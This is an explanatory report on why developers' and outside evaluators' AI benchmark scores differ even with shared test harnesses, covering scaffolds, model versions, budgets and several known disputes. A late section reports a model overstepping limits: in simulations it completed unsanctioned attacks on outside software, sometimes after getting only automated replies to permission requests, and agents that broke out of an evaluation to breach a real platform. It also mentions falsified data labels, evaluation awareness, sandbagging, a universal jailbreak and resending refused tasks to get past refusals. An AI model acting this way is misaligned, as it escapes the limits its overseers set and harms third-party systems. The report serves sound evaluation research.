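# Why shared harnesses do not equalize developer and third-party evaluation results

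## What does a shared harness fix, and what does it leave unequal?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, test each new model and publish the scores, usually in a technical report or "system card". Third-party evaluators test the same models and publish their own scores. They include research groups such as METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, the benchmarking company Vals AI, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two sets of scores do not always agree, and a common remedy is for both sides to run the same published test code, known as a harness.

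A developer can test a model long before release and knows which settings suit it. An outsider has no product to sell and can keep a set of tasks that no developer has seen. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for its own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months before. On the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, which included non-public tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old by then. CAISI had also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science test GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap more likely came from the choice of tasks, which a shared harness would not have changed.

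### One task, from loading to log

A harness has two parts. The framework loads tasks, runs them, scores them and writes logs. The scaffold lets the model act, and includes the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and rules for retrying after an error. People in the field use the term loosely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for the structure around the model, which is roughly the scaffold, while the EleutherAI Evaluation Harness, an older tool for question-and-answer tests, is mostly a framework. So when a developer and an outsider report a shared harness, they may share the framework, the scaffold or both.

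Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. Testers run it with a single command in a framework called Harbor. The command has separate settings for the task set, the cloud service that hosts the test machines, the "agent" (the scaffold), the model and the number of attempts, so a tester can swap one company's model for another's and leave every other setting the same.

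Vals AI shows an example task whose instructions end with a requirement to save a trained model to a given file path. To run a task like this, the framework loads the instructions and starts a sandbox, an isolated machine containing the task's files. The scaffold then composes an opening message with the instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model provider's API.

The tester has little control over what happens next. The provider chooses which checkpoint (saved version of the model's weights) to run, limits output length, and decides which API features to offer. It also applies safeguards through refusal training, which changes the weights, and through separate classifiers and monitors that can block or alter the output.

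The model's reply usually contains a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the result. If the reply is badly formatted, the scaffold's rules determine what happens next. Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, issues a warning and tries again. This repeats until the model declares the work finished or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in an attempt. The framework then runs the tests on whatever the model has left in the sandbox. Under Vals AI's rules, a model that fails one test gets no credit for the task. Finally, the framework writes the log. The log includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, only to the extent that the provider releases it.

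Epoch AI makes the same distinction between prompts and scaffolds, which whoever runs the benchmark controls, and access to the model, which they often don't. When Epoch tested the open model gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service, it used an intermediary that failed to pass on the correct reasoning effort, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels set in the evaluation code.

### Why evaluators began to share code

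The case for shared harnesses dates from a time when tests were much simpler. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the LLaMA paper's figures on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the exam. LLaMA-65B, the largest model in the family, scored 0.637 with Stanford's HELM, 0.636 with MMLU's original code and 0.488 with the EleutherAI harness.

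The prompts differed in small ways, such as a missing topic line. The implementations also scored answers differently. The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM required the model to produce the right letter out of its whole vocabulary. EleutherAI's code at the time compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text. The rankings also changed, with Falcon-40B scoring below LLaMA-65B under HELM but above it under EleutherAI's code.

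Here a common harness fixed nearly the whole problem, because almost nothing but the code could vary. The weights were public, so everyone could run the identical model. No classifier stood between the tester and the output, and a multiple-choice question leaves little room for differences in budget.

With closed models, outsiders could not even see how the developer had run the test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists MMLU scores from outside researchers that were lower than developers had claimed. For one Gemini model, the outside score was 65.22% and the developer's was 71.8%. Stanford CRFM complained that developers gave too little detail about their prompts and did not use open frameworks.

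Agentic tests added a practical reason to share a framework, because without one, someone has to connect every scaffold to every benchmark by hand. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in May 2026. Connecting each pair separately would take at least 1,760 connections, while using one adapter for each agent and each benchmark requires only about a hundred adapters. Shi, Lin and colleagues also ran the same agent and model on the original and ported versions of a benchmark to check that porting had not shifted the scores. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* similarly lists avoiding duplicated effort among the reasons for dropping the company's in-house framework.

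The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, the framework that Apollo chose, as open source in May 2024. An *Inspect* evaluation consists of a dataset, one or more "solvers" that produce the answer (a scaffold can be one of them) and a scorer. METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect, and other government institutions use it too, according to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. CAISI ran its agentic tests of DeepSeek V4 with the simple scaffold that ships with Inspect. Epoch AI runs its internal evaluations on Inspect and publishes its task code for several benchmarks, along with many of the logs.

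Harbor is more established among developers. It grew out of Terminal-Bench, which "virtually every frontier lab" had used by late 2025, according to its makers, Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. Harbor's *Motivation* explains that the popular command-line scaffolds come already connected, so two organisations can share the framework but use different scaffolds. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, and 78.2% with Terminus 2.

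Developer and third-party results are sometimes close anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports Harbor's results and Anthropic's own on FrontierBench, a successor to Terminal-Bench. Opus 5 scored 43.3% in Harbor's evaluation and 44.4% in Anthropic's, which used an open-source scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Harbor's evaluation, which used Codex, and 37.5% in Anthropic's.

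### The gap that remains

To separate the causes, let s(m, h, b, t) be the average score a test would give over many runs.

| Symbol | What it covers | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model version: checkpoint, safeguards, API features | The model provider |
| h | The harness: framework and scaffold | Whoever runs the test |
| b | Token budget, time, attempts, and the effort spent on elicitation | Whoever runs the test, within the limits of money and access |
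| t | The tasks and the scoring rules | The benchmark's authors, and whoever picks the version |

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Under-elicitation occurs when the test setup keeps a model below the performance it could reach. Sandbagging also lowers a score, but it occurs when the model deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights on chosen examples, blurs the distinction between b and m because it is a form of elicitation that also produces a new model version.

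Say the developer publishes s(m1, h1, b1, t1) and the outsider s(m2, h2, b2, t2). If both now run the same harness h, the difference between them is

s(m1, h, b1, t1) − s(m2, h, b2, t2).

A shared harness matches only one of the four inputs behind the developer's and the third party's scores. There is reason to expect equal scores only if the other three also match or their effects happen to cancel. Chance adds a small difference too, because each side does only a handful of runs. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the margins are about two points either way.

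Anthropic's own figures isolate a difference in m. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. When a safety classifier fires on Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, according to a table that the trade magazine R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system card. The magazine's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that refusals affected 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. An outsider who tests Fable 5 with Anthropic's exact harness therefore measures a mixture of two models. The 3.7-point gap would presumably be larger if a refusal ended the attempt.

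Third-party evaluators also differ from one another in this way. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, whereas the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A university group could run the same code as the two institutes and still have a different m.

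Sharing a harness can even widen a gap. In an invented example, a developer and an outsider use the same 100 tasks and the same budget. The developer runs the published harness h on a helpful-only model, a version trained or configured to carry out requests without safety refusals, and solves 70 tasks. The outsider has the public version, which refuses 24 tasks, including 18 it could have solved. Under h a refusal ends the attempt, so the public version would solve 52.

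But the outsider has been using its own harness, h2. When the model refuses a task, h2 resends it with a note that the task is an authorised test. The model then attempts 16 of the 24 refused tasks and solves 12 of them. The outsider publishes a score of 64, six points below the developer's. It then adopts h to make the results comparable, and its score drops to 52, which widens the gap from 6 points to 18.

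The arithmetic is easier to follow with the gap split in two (b and t stay fixed):

s(m1, h) − s(m2, h2) = [s(m1, h) − s(m2, h)] + [s(m2, h) − s(m2, h2)]

6 = 18 + (−12)

The 18 points come from the model version. The −12 is the effect of the harness on the outsider's version, and sharing h removes only this part. The outsider's own code had been making up for weaker access, so a reader who saw a six-point gap could not have known how far apart the two models were. In that sense the 18-point gap is more useful, provided that both sides say which version they tested. Otherwise, a reader may well conclude that the outsider is bad at evaluating models.

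### What the score is meant to support

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the claim the score is meant to support. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations usually test into three types: capability under strong elicitation, controlled comparison, and safeguard robustness. It recommends a different choice of harness for each. OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models, but these categories do not depend on that stake.

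A capability claim is that a model can do a certain kind of task when the setup brings out its best credible performance. To test this, OpenAI wants evaluators to use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. The evaluator holds m and t fixed and looks for the highest s over h and b. If the score is still rising as the budget grows, the result is only a lower bound. A shared harness can understate capability. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which require long chains of tool use, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which summarises a long session so that the model can continue with its earlier findings. If the developer and the outsider both ran a harness without compaction, they could get the same score and both underestimate the model.

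A shared harness is best suited to controlled comparisons, which claim that system A outperforms system B under the same conditions. For these, OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and to use either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. It gives the example of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is likely to complete at a given reliability. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small group of scaffolds within each batch of estimates. When it moved from its earlier framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, it retested models under the new setup.

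The harness can have a large effect on rankings. GPT-5.5 scores 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's chart, as R&D World notes, but about 81 to 83 on the mini-SWE-agent harness that Anthropic used for its own models. On that harness, its lead over the Claude models shrinks or reverses. In this kind of comparison, a single tester runs several models. When a developer and an outsider dispute one model's results, using the same h does not ensure that both received the same m.

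A safeguard robustness evaluation tests whether a model's protections withstand a particular kind of attacker, so it should use a harness that such an attacker would build. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many requests. They then used Codex to write a custom harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn, even after blocks. A standard published harness would have tested the model against a weaker attacker.

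Robustness and capability tests also need different versions of the model. A robustness test needs the safeguards switched on, as users will encounter them, so an outsider with only the public version has the right model. For a capability test, the safeguards need to be removed or bypassed. Unless the outsider first breaks them, the public version will score too low wherever refusals block the work.

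## How often do developers' and outsiders' results differ, and what explained the known disputes?

Developers and outsiders mostly agree on at least one widely used test. Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with scores from its own runs. None of the eight differed significantly. The best-known disputes arose on other kinds of tests, with gaps of about 14 points or more. In most of them, the two sides had tested different versions of a model or given it different amounts of time to think.

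### Close agreement on GPQA

For each developer, Epoch chose the best-performing model that it had already tested on GPQA itself. The models came out between 2023 and 2025. Epoch took the developer's figure from the release paper, a blog post or the model's page on Hugging Face, and then calculated

z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error.

The standard error estimates how much a measured score typically varies by chance. Epoch would have called a difference significant if z had been above about 1.96 or below about -1.96.

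| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

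Mistral had not published its own GPQA score, so Epoch used another evaluator's result, which Mistral had endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. Developers may have a small advantage from knowing which settings suit their models, but the difference could also be chance, since pooling the seven results gives a z of only about 1.1.

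Epoch's method would have missed inflation of less than roughly 4 to 6 points, because its standard errors run from 2.0 to 3.2 points. The test is probably also lenient because much of a standard error that size reflects which questions happen to be in the exam, and both sides presumably used the same questions. Epoch also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, which means asking the model the same question many times and submitting its most common answer.

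Scoring disputes over question-and-answer tests, like the one over MMLU, are easy to settle by sharing the code. The model has no tools to use and no long session to keep track of, so the scaffold does almost nothing.

The sample also leaves out the hardest cases, because Epoch could only include models it could run, and several of the best-known disputes began with a version that outsiders couldn't get. Epoch warns that it looked at one model per developer and one benchmark, and that the results may not carry over to other tests.

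Developers' and outsiders' results on GPQA now have little room to differ. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six recent models with GPQA scores between 92.6% and 96.0%.

The footnotes to that announcement show how many more choices an agentic test involves. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used Claude scores obtained with the official settings, whereas Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 had used modified tasks and grading. On BenchCAD, OpenAI printed Claude scores that reflect three modifications to the test. On the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code and no unnecessary test files, similar to one that Codex gives it. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort level. Two scores under the same benchmark name can therefore come from different tasks, graders, prompts or effort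 levels, and the close agreement on GPQA is weak evidence of how often agentic results differ.

The famous disputes cannot show how often results differ either, because people noticed them for their large gaps. They are more useful for working out causes. Two of the models in Epoch's table, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, were involved in disputes on other tests.

### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

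FrontierMath is a collection of advanced mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch created it, and OpenAI commissioned the core set of problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of them. Most rival models scored around 2%. In April 2025, after o3's release, Epoch published its own result for the model, about 10%.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, an article for the trade publication TechRepublic, reports that both the model and the benchmark changed between the tests. OpenAI's December result came from a prerelease version of o3, and the number of problems in FrontierMath changed after that. Either change could affect a score even if the same code ran both tests.

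A similar gap had already appeared with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort and prompted to use a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. With Epoch's scaffold, it solved 11%. Epoch said that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computing time per problem, or a different problem set, but that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

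An employee of the European AI Office who had been puzzled by the scores wrote the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. In his own trials, o3-mini did worse on school competition problems than he had done in ninth grade, which was hard to reconcile with its 32% on a research-level test. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, replied in the comments that OpenAI had announced two very different scores for each model, one of 10% or lower and the other of 25% or higher.

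Epoch's results were close to OpenAI's own lower figures, which removes much of the conflict. The public dispute was about the higher figures. Glazer did not know exactly how OpenAI had obtained those, but he thought it might have used some combination of extreme computing time, tools, scaffolding and majority voting. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the same performance from the model.

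Glazer had the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run, and they were extremely long. The model used the additional length to recheck its reasoning, catch errors and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in. This is good evidence that reasoning time contributed to the 21-point gap, but it doesn't show how much came from time rather than the Python tool or the scaffold.

OpenAI and Epoch also disagreed about which problems the model could solve. OpenAI reported that it solved more than 28% of the problems in the hardest of the three tiers, barely below its overall score. Epoch found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. The difference might be due to longer reasoning helping most on hard problems, or to a different selection of problems.

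If OpenAI had published its scaffold, Epoch could have copied the tools and prompts, but it couldn't have bought as much reasoning time, because OpenAI didn't offer that much to customers. A shared harness would have removed only part of the o3-mini gap. For o3, the difference between the prerelease model and the released one would also have remained.

OpenAI's relationship to FrontierMath made the dispute harder to resolve. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. For those 50, a holdout set, it was to receive only the statements. Epoch acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement.

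One of those mathematicians, commenting on the European AI Office employee's essay, thought that OpenAI was probably tuning its models towards FrontierMath, at least indirectly. That wouldn't easily explain the gap, even if true, because a model that had learned from the problems would also do better in Epoch's tests, unless OpenAI had tested a different version or Epoch had added problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Access to the solutions is still a reason to doubt what a high score means.

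The disputed mathematics problems are no longer at the limit of what models can do. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the corrected version of Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added later.

### Two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The same o3 announcement led to a second dispute, which is easier to interpret because one outside group measured both scores. The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI tests, sets of visual puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. In December 2024, OpenAI invited it to test o3 before release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

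The difference in computing power came from how many times the model tried each task. OpenAI chose two settings, one with 6 samples per task, at an estimated cost of $26, and one with 1,024, at an estimated $4,560.

Four months later, ARC Prize tested the released version of o3. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer on seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. Solving all seven would have raised the score to 60%.

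At high effort, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because it found that the tasks that came back sooner were more often correct, and that weaker settings also tended to fail on the missing ones. The 82% is therefore weak evidence that the released o3 performs close to the preview.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and ARC Prize lists the differences. Unlike the text-only preview, the release also accepted images, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and product use. Customers could not get as much computing power as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set but had not trained the release directly on the benchmark.

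Training on that set is legitimate, since its purpose is to teach solvers the format, but it makes the 75.7% a poor predictor of what a customer would get. In December, ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much it had contributed.

Computing power alone may not account for the drop, and the other changes may also have contributed. Increasing the preview's samples from 6 to 1,024 added about 12 points, while the released model at medium effort scored almost 23 points lower than the preview did with 6 samples. This comparison is rough because the number of samples and the effort setting control different things.

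These results also make Crouse's explanation of the FrontierMath gap more convincing. OpenAI announced both of its high scores at the same December event, presumably for the same early model, and later confirmed that customers never received that model.

A shared harness would have made very little difference here. ARC Prize tested both versions on the same 100 private tasks, which it controlled, and the score still fell by 23 to 47 points, depending on the settings compared. It publishes the harness it used for the April runs, so anyone can repeat them on the public tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the December runs.

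ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. OpenAI lists 98.5% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. It also lists 99.9% for Astra on the newer ARC-AGI-3, and that score has led to a different kind of dispute, over the harness itself.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena ranks chat models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns these votes into ratings. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena rating of 1417, which placed it second. That rating was for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the different version whose weights Meta had released to the public, it ranked around 32nd.

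Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. LMArena also changed its policies.

Both versions went through the same website, with the same voting procedure and rating formula. In that sense they already shared a harness, but the dispute still arose because Meta had submitted a different model.

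Epoch's GPQA comparison also includes Maverick. Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67.0%, a difference well within chance. The misleading result from the same launch was on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Tuning a model's style can win votes without improving its knowledge of chemistry, so Meta had a reason to submit a specially tuned version to LMArena but not to use one for GPQA.

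### Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified

xAI's Grok 4 is the clearest case in which the scaffold seems to explain the gap. SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model fixes real bugs in open-source software, as checked by running tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Grok 4 scored 72–75% with xAI's own scaffold and 58.6% with SWE-agent, a public scaffold. They put the difference at 14 to 16 points.

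Zhang and colleagues took these numbers from reports by Vals AI and Anthropic. They argue that, on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice of model does, and they cite Grok 4 as one example. In their table, they treat the model as fixed and attribute the whole gap to changes in the tools, how the scaffold builds the model's context, and what it can observe.

That is probably close to right, but the published scores alone don't prove it. A score from xAI's scaffold likely also reflects xAI's choices of effort and budget, and possibly a model version different from the public one. Still, a scaffold effect could plausibly be this large. Zhang and colleagues cite independent measurements on the same benchmark in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

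As with Maverick, there was no comparable dispute on GPQA, where xAI reported 87.5% and Epoch measured 87.0%. Because GPQA is a multiple-choice exam, xAI's engineering could not raise the score. Bug-fixing involves finding the right files, editing them and rerunning the tests, and a good scaffold can help with every step.

If xAI and the outsiders had all used the same scaffold, most of their disagreement would probably have disappeared. Their scores would probably have been in the high fifties with SWE-agent and in the low seventies with xAI's scaffold. Which score to rely on would still depend on whether the claim is about capability or a controlled comparison.

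SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit that found faulty tests in the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI's published coding results for GPT-6 Astra do not include it.

### An outside score above the developer's

In each of these disputes, either the outside score was lower or the released model did worse than the version that produced the headline score. Outside scores aren't always lower, though. OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its launch announcement. Anthropic, a competitor, has reported the same figure, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, reported 60%.

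The two-point difference is about the margin of error on the earlier Terminal-Bench leaderboard, so it may be due to chance. If anything, OpenAI's result should be higher, because it reports its highest score across effort levels. An outsider can match or beat that score when the model is publicly sold and the task doesn't trigger its safeguards.

Small differences can still affect a ranking. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads its nearest competitor on this benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1, by 57.9% to 55.8%. The gap between Astra's two published scores is as large as that lead. A shared scaffold and a fixed effort level would make the comparison between the two models fairer, but only more runs would reduce the chance error.

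### Does GPT-6 Astra stay within its authorised scope?

A more serious disagreement about safety appeared in September 2026. OpenAI's test suggested that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of a task. But in a simulation by the UK's AISI, Astra went beyond its limits more often than Sol.

| Share of runs in which the model went out of bounds | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
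|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 0% | 48% |
| AISI's simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |

AISI and OpenAI wrote different tasks and counted different actions, so these percentages measure different things. AISI's result is not a failed attempt to reproduce OpenAI's.

OpenAI built its test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached the Hugging Face platform. In the test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives a difficult security exercise with one target it has permission to attack. OpenAI also plants a second, realistic-looking internal service that is off limits. A run counts as well behaved if the model does not try to exploit that service.

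AISI based its scenarios on other incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The model again works on a hard security exercise, but this time earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The internet is simulated, with other language models writing the replies to everything Astra does, so it cannot reach any real system. The percentages are the share of runs in which the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise.

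OpenAI's test therefore had one forbidden target inside a small network, while AISI's had what looked like the whole internet. OpenAI counted attempts, and AISI counted only completed attacks. AISI's standard is stricter, so this difference can't explain why AISI's figure for Astra is higher.

Safeguards probably can't explain the reversal either. AISI had the cyber classifiers switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI tested Sol without production safeguards, and presumably did the same with Astra. AISI tested Astra before its public release, so the model version may have differed slightly, but a late change would have to be very large to turn 29.2% into zero, and it would not explain why Sol's rate was so much lower in AISI's simulation than in OpenAI's test.

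The exact wording of the task has a large effect. In an earlier round of AISI's testing, which OpenAI included in its system card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the same model went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs.

A single evaluator's results can also change within a month, as AISI's figure for Astra did when it rose from 12% to 29.2%. Revised scenarios, a different checkpoint or a different way of counting could each have caused the increase.

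AISI found that Astra considered the scope limits in its chain of thought in every run of a subset chosen because those runs were more likely to go wrong. It tried to request permission in 81% of cases. It received only an automated reply, and in 27% of cases it went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated. Help Net Security reports that Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never requested permission, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack.

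In both tests, the model may also have realised it was being tested, which AISI regards as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure overstates what it would do on the real internet. AISI is cautious about excusing the attacks on that basis, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

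In OpenAI's test, the same suspicion could make a model look better than it is, because a model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave the forbidden service alone. OpenAI found significantly more reasoning about grading and monitoring in that test than in simulated everyday coding work. Most of Astra's reasoning of this kind was about whether the task had been made impossible on purpose. Awareness of being tested could therefore lower OpenAI's figure and raise AISI's.

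Outsiders have also found good behaviour. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra and found a large improvement over Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not take this as substantial evidence that Astra is well aligned, because it had only three days for testing and the model often showed awareness of being evaluated. AISI itself found no sabotage when it had Astra help with simulated AI safety research. Whether Astra looks better or worse than Sol seems to depend more on the task than on who runs it.

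OpenAI may have corrected the kind of failure it had seen in July without correcting the failures in AISI's scenarios. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to explain how its test relates to the July incident and to Astra's training. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI published its own report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September.

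A reader deciding how far to trust Astra learns more from the two results together than from either alone. Running AISI's scenarios through OpenAI's code, or OpenAI's scenarios through AISI's code, might show whether the simulation affects the model's behaviour. If both organisations had agreed on one test from the start, they would have reported similar numbers and missed this difference.

### What a shared harness would have removed

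The table assumes that both sides share the framework and the scaffold but keep the model version, budget and tasks they each used. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has rerun these tests with everything else held fixed.

| Dispute | Headline figure | Later or outside figure | What differed | Would a shared harness have removed the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Prerelease model, problem set, and probably computing time and scaffold | Mostly not |
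| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | Reasoning time, Python tool, scaffold, possibly the problem set | In part |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% (preview) | 41% and 53% (release) | Model version, training data, computing power | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place | About 32nd place | Model version | No, the platform was already the same |
| Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified | 72–75% | 58.6% | Scaffold, possibly budget and model version | Probably most of it |
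| GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 60% | Unclear, and chance could account for it | There may be no real gap to remove |
| Astra and Sol going out of scope | 0% and 48% | 29.2% and 6.3% | Tasks, environment and what counted as a violation | No, these are different tests |

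## How much does a score move when only the harness changes?

In experiments that keep the model and tasks fixed, changing the harness has moved scores by as little as under one point and as much as almost 48. The largest gaps appear when a model and a harness work badly together, or when the harnesses offer different tools. Switching between well-maintained coding harnesses usually moves a model's score by less than five points, which is often hard to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs of the same test. Nearly all of these experiments change the scaffold and keep the framework, so they mainly show what developers and third-party evaluators gain by sharing a scaffold.

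### Experiments that found large effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. All three scaffolds ran in Inspect with GAIA's official scorer.

ReAct, the simplest scaffold, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner breaks the task into parts, an actor carries them out, and a rater checks progress. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, and the plan then goes into a fresh prompt with tool access. Starace planned 6,255 runs, with each of five models attempting every question three times with each scaffold, and completed 5,907 of them.

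The largest gap was 28 points, on GAIA's harder Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a technical fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves it.

| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold on Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong (points) | Same gap without the runs hit by the fault (points) |
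|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's API sometimes returned an error code that its published software library could not read, which ended the run. Most of these failures occurred in the two scaffolds that plan ahead, so counting them as wrong answers lowers those scores and narrows the gap. Starace treats the larger figures, which leave out the failed runs, as the corrected ones. They could still be too high. The error came from a tool that fetches web pages, and if the questions that needed it were harder than average, leaving out the failed runs inflated the planning scaffolds' scores.

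The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct kept those from Inspect's standard GAIA setup, which include a web browser but not the search tool and text editor that the others had. In Starace's regression, Opus does almost equally well with the two planning scaffolds, so nearly all of its gap is between ReAct and those two. That gap is still a harness effect, since tools are part of the scaffold, but it doesn't show that planning caused the improvement. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier Level 1 questions. It scored only 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools.

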